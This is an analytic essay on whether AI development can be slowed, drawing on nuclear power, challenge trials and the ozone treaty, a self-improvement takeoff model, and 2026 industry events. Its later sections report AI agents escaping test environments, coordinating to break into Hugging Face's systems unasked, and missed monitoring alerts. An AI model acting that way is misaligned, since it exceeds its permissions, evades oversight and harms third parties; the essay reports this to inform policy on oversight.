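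The restraint on nuclear power is now weakening. *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End* (Heinberg, 2026) describes how the closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up nearly a fifth of the world's oil shipments and left governments desperate for other sources of energy. Far more Americans approve of nuclear power than did a decade or two ago, and Bill Gates and Amazon are investing in small reactors, though Heinberg expects these to fail. AI companies are among the most eager customers. Guerra and Khlaaf report that these companies want between five and fifty gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. According to C3 News Mag, Constellation Energy has agreed to reopen a plant at Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, and sell all its electricity to Microsoft.

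By these estimates, the restraint in Germany did more harm than good, and the American rules probably did too. The fear of accidents was reasonable, but the coal that people burned instead was far more dangerous. People who want to hold back AI can cite nuclear power as evidence that restraint is possible, but it is also evidence that restraint can do harm.

### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a *human challenge trial*, they deliberately infect volunteers, so they need fewer people and get an answer sooner. Some deliberate infection studies have been appalling. At the Willowbrook School in New York, researchers gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children between 1954 and 1971. Outrage over this and other abuses led Congress to pass a law in 1974 that created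 *institutional review boards*, committees that decide whether medical research is ethical.

These boards limited challenge trials without ending them. Researchers ran at least sixty between 1970 and 2018. When COVID-19 arrived, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in one. Researchers in Britain infected volunteers about a year into the pandemic, after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

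AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have saved two months. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million Americans over 25 months. If those losses were spread evenly, ending it two months sooner would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. A second method, which compares death rates before and after vaccination, gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved.

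Both figures assume that researchers would have had everything ready by July 2020, when the large ordinary trials began. AI Impacts itself says that preparation usually takes at least a year and could take eight months at best. Even at that speed, work would have had to start in November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. If it had started in March 2020, researchers would have been ready in November, just as Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. They could have gone faster by exposing volunteers directly to sick people, and might then have had an answer by May. AI Impacts calls this idea very speculative, and notes that factories might not have been able to make the vaccine any sooner.

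The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study with a similarly wide range, which estimates that challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that they might not have saved any time. Of the three cases, this one has the largest claimed loss of life but some of the weakest evidence for it.

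The explanation for the review boards' caution is more convincing. Board members share the disgrace if a study they approved goes wrong, but the researchers get the credit if it leads to a great discovery. Nobody can appeal against a refusal, and the board loses nothing when a useful trial doesn't happen. Drug companies had billions of dollars to gain from speed, but they could not approve the studies themselves. The boards have probably prevented another Willowbrook. Whether they also led to many deaths in 2020 depends mostly on how quickly researchers could have prepared.

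Attitudes have changed since then. *Human challenge trials have never been more popular*, a magazine editorial from December 2025, credits the pandemic with increasing interest in the trials and argues for running more of them.

### What AI has in common with them

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be powerful, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would risk much more than a fine, because doctors and hospitals might refuse to work with it again. Memorable disasters help sustain such norms. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, although its radiation killed at most a few people in the following years. Critics of challenge trials still cite abuses from half a century ago.

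AI Impacts' greatest doubt about the three cases is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technology. The benefits of a stable climate or cleaner air are spread over millions of people, so no company could have collected much of the money. AI companies charge their customers directly. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a commenter adds that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year, whereas a nuclear plant takes far longer to pay for itself. This makes it harder to find politicians who will support strict rules for AI. The difference in profit is the most important one, and it makes AI harder to hold back than any of the three technologies.

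It is also too late to hold back AI the way geoengineering was held back. A few respected scientists can keep a subject taboo while hardly anyone works on it, but thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Preventing people from using AI might not stop its development either. Reactor builders had to build reactors to learn, but an AI company with enough money can test and improve a model privately.

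Local restraint would also achieve less with AI than with nuclear power. When Italy gave up nuclear power, it removed the risk from Italian reactors even though France kept building its own. If one superintelligent system could endanger everyone, Italy would gain very little by giving up AI while France carried on. Restraint as successful as that on nuclear power, which dozens of countries have forgone and dozens of others have not, would then fail to remove the danger from AI.

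In other ways AI is quite similar to these technologies. AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that the lessons of nuclear power would carry over better if powerful AI turned out to need large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. The leading systems of 2026 do need both. But a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one updating a search engine, a problem inspectors don't have with reactors. *The axis of US decline* treats opposition to data centres and AI as a repeat of the old opposition to reactors, and presents both as harmful. If the comparison is sound, local campaigns could slow AI even without a national decision to do so.

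Review boards may be the most useful model, because they supervise research as well as the finished product. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project*, a repost of the AI Impacts article, suggests that AI resembles drug development in that some of the danger arises before a company releases anything. A board that could refuse to permit a training run, and whose members had no stake in the profits, would be one form of the brakes Carlsmith wants. It would probably be too cautious at times, as medical boards are, but that might be acceptable for AI if the board also had some reason to approve runs when the evidence of safety was good.

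The means of holding back a technology take time to build. American opponents of nuclear power took about fourteen years to get from Bodega Bay to the end of almost all new reactor construction. Germany decided within months of Fukushima to close its reactors, but took another twelve years to close the last one. Review boards could immediately slow challenge trials in 2020 because Congress had created the boards 46 years earlier.

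## How fast AI could improve once it does its own research

A government needs years to set up review boards or inspectors for AI. Whether it has that long depends largely on what happens when AI takes over the work of AI researchers. Many people who expect a sudden takeoff and many who expect a gradual one agree that AI will take over this work. They first disagree about whether each improvement in AI would then make the next one arrive sooner or later.

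### A model of self-improvement

Economists have a simple model of research that turns this disagreement into a question about two numbers. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. If *A* doubles, half as many chips can do the same job. Let *E* be the effort that goes into research. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

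where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually less than 1, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves, which is the effect Thorstad described in drugs and computer chips.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6. Doubling the research effort *E* makes software improve 1.87 times as fast (2^0.9). Doubling the software level *A* alone cuts the growth rate to 0.66 of what it was (2^−0.6). As long as people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to make up for this. Once AI does the research, doubling *A* also doubles *E*, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate then changes by a factor of 1.87 × 0.66, or about 1.23, so each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last.

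In general, once AI does the research, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio *r* = λ/β is more than 1. Good's intelligence explosion requires this. In the example, *r* is 1.5.

The table shows how much depends on these exponents, assuming the first doubling takes six months and the growth rate stays fixed within each doubling. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

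| λ − β | *r*, if λ is 0.9 | Time for ten doublings | Time for the last five | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 28 months | 7 months | 4 weeks |
| 0 | 1 | 60 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| −0.3 | 0.75 | 182 months | 134 months | 39 months |

Suppose that AI becomes uncontrollable at the tenth doubling. In the accelerating case, a government that starts to respond on the first day has 28 months. The unprepared country from the earlier example needs 24, so it would just manage. But if officials are not convinced until after five doublings, they have seven months left, which is too short even for the prepared country, which needs eight. In the steady case, the same delay would leave 30 months, enough for both countries.

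The accelerating case is also hard to recognise at first, because its second doubling takes 4.9 months instead of six, a difference that could easily be a measurement error. It can't continue for ever, since the formula implies infinitely many doublings by month 32. Software would reach some limit before then, but nobody knows whether that limit is a hundred times today's efficiency or a billion times.

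### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from the period when people did the research. If software improves at a steady pace while research effort rises steadily, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so *r* is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of effort.

Both are hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. On that estimate, *r* would be 1 if research effort also grew sixfold, 1.6 if it tripled, and 0.8 if it grew tenfold. Researchers are fairly easy to count, but effort also includes the compute they use for experiments, and there is no agreed way to combine the two.

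In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such data that AI's contribution to research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even without more chips. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Epoch AI's estimate of *r* for Stockfish, a chess program, was lower, at about 0.8.

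The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. It simulates a company from when AI can replace all its programmers, to when AI can replace all its researchers, to superintelligence. The most important ability in the later stages is *research taste*, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The group based its estimate of how quickly AI's taste would improve on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other tasks.

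In the middle simulation, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. But the full model also includes better coding and a growing supply of chips, so a quick takeoff is possible even where taste alone would not sustain one. Eli Lifland, who works on the model, combined its results with his own judgement and gave a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three years. Davidson's 2023 odds were similar, although he measured from an earlier starting point.

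These probabilities look more precise than they are. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. One part of its previous model did not allow for ideas getting harder to find, which effectively set β to zero. Correcting this and other assumptions made the expected date of fully automated coding three to five years later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the newer model for depending too heavily on one input, which determines whether the length of the tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially. Changing that input alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

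### What could slow AI research down

AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Suppose labour and compute are equally important, so that *E* is the square root of labour times compute. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling AI labour raises *E* by only 41%. With λ at 0.9 and β at 0.6, progress then slows instead of speeding up, and ten doublings take 100 months instead of 28. An explosion would require *r* to be more than 2.

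The shortage of compute is probably the best argument against a fast takeoff, but it assumes that companies keep doing the same kind of research. AI Futures Project forecasters expect that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would choose research that needs less compute. Better software also reduces the compute many experiments need, and a good researcher can learn more from each one. Companies are also still buying chips. It is unclear how far these changes would relieve the shortage, because no company has yet had far more research labour than it could use.

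Training also takes time, and a better method doesn't improve the AI researchers until the company has trained a new model with it. If each doubling needed at least three months of training, the accelerating case would take 36 months instead of 28, and the last five doublings would take 15 months instead of seven. Those 15 months would give the prepared country enough time even if it waited until the first five doublings were over. Eth and Davidson think companies could find ways around long training runs, for example by improving an existing model instead of starting again.

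Some research tasks may also be much harder to automate than others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares software tasks by how long they would take a person. When the results are easy and inexpensive to check, AI can do tasks about 20 times as long as it can on METR's standard tests. Redwood had expected them to be only four times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' work, AI can manage only a third to a half of the length it manages on METR's tests. So an AI that could usually do ten-hour tasks on METR's tests might do 200-hour tasks that are easy to check, but only three- to five-hour tasks from a company's ordinary work.

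Even a small share of work that only people can do would limit how much AI could speed up research. If AI did 80% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only five times as fast. At 95% it could go 20 times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. The tasks hardest for AI could therefore hold progress back for years, then stop mattering within months as AI learned to do the last few. This would delay the takeoff but could make it more sudden.

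### The pace in 2026

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is the most direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research. METR based the estimate on the company's scores on a combined measure of ability, and the 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR got a lower figure when it included other companies' models, and suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

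Doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling the research effort. Suppose half of earlier progress came from more compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If experiments matter as much as labour, tripling the progress in methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra uses this reasoning to estimate a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because the company has already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speedup. The two figures are close, but both are rough, so the agreement may be partly luck.

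On the same assumptions, quadrupling the old pace instead of doubling it would require methods to improve at seven times their original rate, which would take 49 times the original labour. Whether AI can supply that much depends on how quickly AI labour becomes cheaper and better. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better methods had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in AI's abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. If methods supplied three-quarters of earlier progress, they would need to improve only 2.3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and the labour needed would fall from nine times the original amount to about five times. But Kaplan also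 called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the objection about experiments, because finding better methods can take a great many chips even when those methods produce most of the progress.

METR's findings surprised forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress had been about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Their simplest methods, which extend recent trends, give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

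Lifland and colleagues also went back to their earlier model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a middle date of February 2027. This result deserves less trust than the simpler ones because it relies on a few simulations from a model that had just made a bad forecast. They reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

Christiano, who made the best-known case for the gradual view in 2018, has also become much more worried. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. It also notes that many people remain sceptical. Christiano's new view is compatible with his 2018 argument, which was about how smooth progress would be, not how soon it would come.

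None of this establishes that *r* is above 1. When AI goes from doing a quarter of the research to doing all of it, research effort rises greatly, and progress speeds up whatever *r* is. *r* then determines whether the acceleration continues. But a large enough initial boost could be dangerous by itself. If the first doubling after full automation took one month instead of six, the first five doublings would take eight months and all ten would take only 30, even in the slowing case.

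Evidence from outside Anthropic is more mixed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the trend and five points higher than the previous record. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it the same month, so the gain was not confined to one company, but two models are too few to establish a new trend.

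An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, made a larger jump in a narrower field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found it about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. AI Impacts only counted jumps of at least ten years, so it would not have included this one. But a seven-month jump would cut the prepared country's margin from ten months to three.

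In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one of its Gemini 4 models to more compute and organisational investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Conditions may have changed by then, or he may have been using the term more loosely. The October report is better evidence about the period it covers because it included measurements, unlike his remark.

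AI writes most of the code at Anthropic too. Two companies can have similar shares of AI-written code but very different changes in their pace of work, so the share is a poor guide to how close either is to a takeoff.

### Measurements that would settle the question

A better guide would be the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Every few months, a company could train a small model with its latest methods and record how much compute it took to match an older model. This would separate the gains from better methods from the gains from extra chips. If the company also recorded how much AI labour and experimental compute it had used, outside researchers could estimate *r* directly, instead of relying on data from the years when people did the research.

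Companies could measure how much AI research depends on compute for experiments by giving similar teams different amounts of it. If a team with half the chips makes nearly as much progress, compute does little to limit research. If its progress falls by almost half, extra AI labour will achieve little without more chips. The results would apply only to current kinds of research, so companies would have to repeat the test as AI took over more of the work.

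They could also assign tasks at random to researchers with and without the newest AI, because people judge their own speed badly. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, but Anthropic's twelvefold figure still comes from its staff's impressions. Such trials should include open-ended research as well as tasks with easily checked answers, since the tasks that are hard to automate may limit how fast research can go.

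Once AI does nearly all the research, the time between doublings would be the most important number. If the first doubling takes six months, the second would take 4.9 months in the accelerating case, six in the steady case and 7.4 in the slowing case. Measurements accurate to within a few weeks could distinguish the three cases after 11 months. In the accelerating case, that would leave 17 months before the tenth doubling. If the company then took three months to share the results, the prepared country would still have six months to spare, while the unprepared one would be ten months late.

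## Whether warnings bring action: the ozone layer, and AI in 2026

Accurate measurements of AI's progress are no use if nobody acts on them, and Yudkowsky predicts in his fire alarm argument that people won't act until it is too late. One way to test this is to look at how long people took to respond to real warnings. The ozone layer is a good test because scientists warned of the damage years before anyone had seen it, and the chemicals responsible were profitable. AI in 2026 is a less complete test because the response is only a few months old.

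### From a paper to a treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. According to UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, losing ozone increases the risk of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. In the early 1970s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs don't burn, aren't very poisonous and hardly react with anything.

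In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland had worked this out from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet observed any ozone loss.

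| Date | Event | Time since the paper | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their paper | | |
| March 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 9 months |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole | 10 years 11 months | 7 years 2 months |
| September 1987 | Countries adopt the Montreal Protocol | 13 years 3 months | 2 years 4 months |
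| January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force | 14 years 6 months | 1 year 3 months |

People acted on the warning quickly. Oregon passed the first ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and one large American manufacturer gave them up the same year. Sweden announced a national ban in January 1978, two months before the United States. They acted when no harm from CFCs was visible, which is the best evidence in the ozone case against the fire alarm argument. But replacing CFCs in spray cans was the easiest part of the response, because other gases worked just as well and often cost less. Companies went on using CFCs in refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids, and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s.

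Most governments did little during the seven years after the American ban, partly because the evidence seemed to be getting weaker. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2–4%. In March 1985, countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025) describes as recognising ozone depletion as a global problem. The convention did not require any country to reduce CFCs.

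Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. Farman had seen low readings a few years earlier but suspected that his old instrument was faulty. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its data-processing software marked such low readings as possible errors. It therefore took several years for anyone to report the hole, even with the right instruments in place.

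The ozone hole made the negotiations more urgent, but governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the hole. Researchers were still flying aircraft through it to find out, and they announced their main results two weeks after the diplomats finished. The Protocol committed rich countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the limits, and rich countries had to end nearly all CFC production by 1996.

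### Slow damage and slow recovery

The Vienna Convention and the bans on spray cans came before anyone had reported visible harm, but the binding limits on production came afterwards. Those limits were late but still in time, because the damage was gradual and the atmosphere can repair it, though very slowly. One of the main CFCs lasts about 50 years in the air on average, so about half of what is there today will still be there in 35 years.

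Scientists assess the ozone layer every four years. According to the 2022 assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The latest edition, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, is due in full at the end of the year, though its executive summary is already out. NOAA (2026) reported in November that this year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. It attributed the hole's size to unusual weather and still expects the layer to recover later this century. Without the fall in ozone-destroying chemicals since 2000, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger than its peak of 10.5 million.

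Even a treaty this successful needs monitoring. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. The Protocol also lets companies use some of these chemicals as ingredients in other products. Leaks from such uses, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

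Binding limits began 14 and a half years after the ozone warning. In the earlier example, the two countries had 18 months' warning. Even the fast part of the ozone response, from the report of the hole to the Protocol's entry into force, took 43 months. The case shows that governments can act on a scientific warning, but it gives little reason to think they could act quickly enough for AI.

### Why countries could agree

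A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments therefore had few factories to regulate and few owners to persuade.

DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1981, when it no longer expected regulation. In 1986 it announced that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if rules guaranteed a market for them. The prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, so governments didn't need to wait for a finished one. Some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to an amendment to reduce those too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) is about the amendment's tenth anniversary.

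The Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, and later some products containing CFCs. Losing customers is the kind of penalty that can get rivals out of a prisoner's dilemma. The Protocol came into force only once countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to go first alone. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them. Eventually every country joined.

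The United States may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country acted, American CFC controls would cost about $21 billion over the long term and bring more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, cutting CFCs made sense for the United States whatever other countries did.

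AI also has few leading producers, and they depend on chips that governments can refuse to sell. But AI has no substitute like the new coolants, which keep food just as cold as the old ones did. Customers who want a more capable AI would have to settle for a less capable one. The American government could estimate how many skin cancers protecting the ozone layer would prevent, but nobody has a comparable figure for the benefit of slowing AI.

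### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

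Almost three years later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still rejected the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI. "The Adolescence of Technology", which he published in January, warned of serious dangers from AI (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He called stopping or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI is simple and authoritarian countries would carry on. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he wrote later, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree, and by September Amodei wanted to slow down.

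### The break-ins of summer 2026

The change followed a series of incidents in which AI systems got out of the closed environments where companies were testing them. In the most serious one, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The agents did this without being asked, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it for several days.

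OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in late May an internal team noticed models reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

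Like the students who ignored the smoke, the staff on duty saw that something was happening but concluded that it wasn't an emergency. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had turned to forbidden methods to solve hard tasks. People who notice a warning still have to work out what kind of warning it is, which took weeks in this case.

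Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack among themselves over several days. METR published it on 26 August, about three months after the first sign, and OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

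Many people saw the incident as the warning shot that safety researchers had been expecting. But *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among the signers of a letter on 24 July urging the American government not to ban models that anyone can download. Three days later, dozens of companies announced an alliance to build freely available AI for defence against hackers. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted this response. Better defences may well be useful, but they don't slow AI down.

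### Amodei's call to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly accused both companies of lax security and of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but he didn't mean that they should stop training models.

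Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face agents, although they did little damage, had behaved in a way that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

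He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

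This is a fair point about research on the models themselves, but it applies less to the other possible purposes of a pause. Governments could have used six months in 2023 to write reporting rules or train inspectors, neither of which requires a dangerous model to experiment on. Amodei considered whether a pause would make the next model safer, but not how it could improve the response time R.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

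- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors inside them in the same way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from governments.
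- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. For the global step, Amodei described agreements of increasing difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder, and a full pause would be hardest.

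### The response

Other industry leaders responded within days. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, and that slowing down would be well worth it. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported slowing down.

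President Trump dismissed the warnings as "negative forces". According to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), several Republicans were reluctant to regulate AI because they feared China would win the race. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, told the companies to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, since they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Others suspected that Anthropic was advertising itself before selling shares to the public. Mixed motives make it harder for a rival or a government to trust a company's promise, but they don't make the danger less real. Fear of legal claims might even be a more dependable reason for caution than goodwill.

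Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few firms from one country would set the rules for everyone. He also opposed Amodei's request that the American government exempt the leading companies from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the talks that a joint slowdown would require.

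### What had changed by December

Ten days after the suit, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company giving something up because of a warning. OpenAI could act quickly because it already had the tests and standards, and needed nobody else's consent.

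The delay was short, though. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2.

| Company | What its chief executive said in September | Precautions by December | Leading models released in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Companies must slow the pace of improvement | Committed to embedded evaluators | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
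| OpenAI | Slower progress would be well worth its cost | Agreed to outside evaluators, postponed its share sale, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and monitored more of its training | GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents did not cover reinforcement learning at all when METR and Redwood Research began testing it, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026). OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. Evaluators and monitoring can make a dangerous model easier to catch, but neither limits how fast a company improves the next one. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, also pointed out that until the commitments were firm and public, the evaluators would be there voluntarily and on the company's terms.

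The November releases don't prove that the companies broke their word. Both chief executives had described slower progress, not a halt, and OpenAI (November 2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. If AI's help had doubled progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 14 points a year to 28, and the companies had then slowed to 20, they would still be setting records ahead of the old trend. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because nobody has published how fast the companies would otherwise have moved. By December OpenAI's leaders were also proposing that companies agree on limits to capability, and the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI, but no joint limit was in force.

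These events weaken the claim that no signal would move people to act. Although nobody had died, within about two months of the break-in the heads of four rival companies had publicly supported slowing down and one company had withheld a model, so fear of looking foolish was evidently not stopping them.

Competition better explains why the companies didn't slow down. AFP's September report, which Geo News published, found that none of them was willing to ease off alone. They lacked a way to act together, such as an enforceable agreement or a law that applied to all of them.

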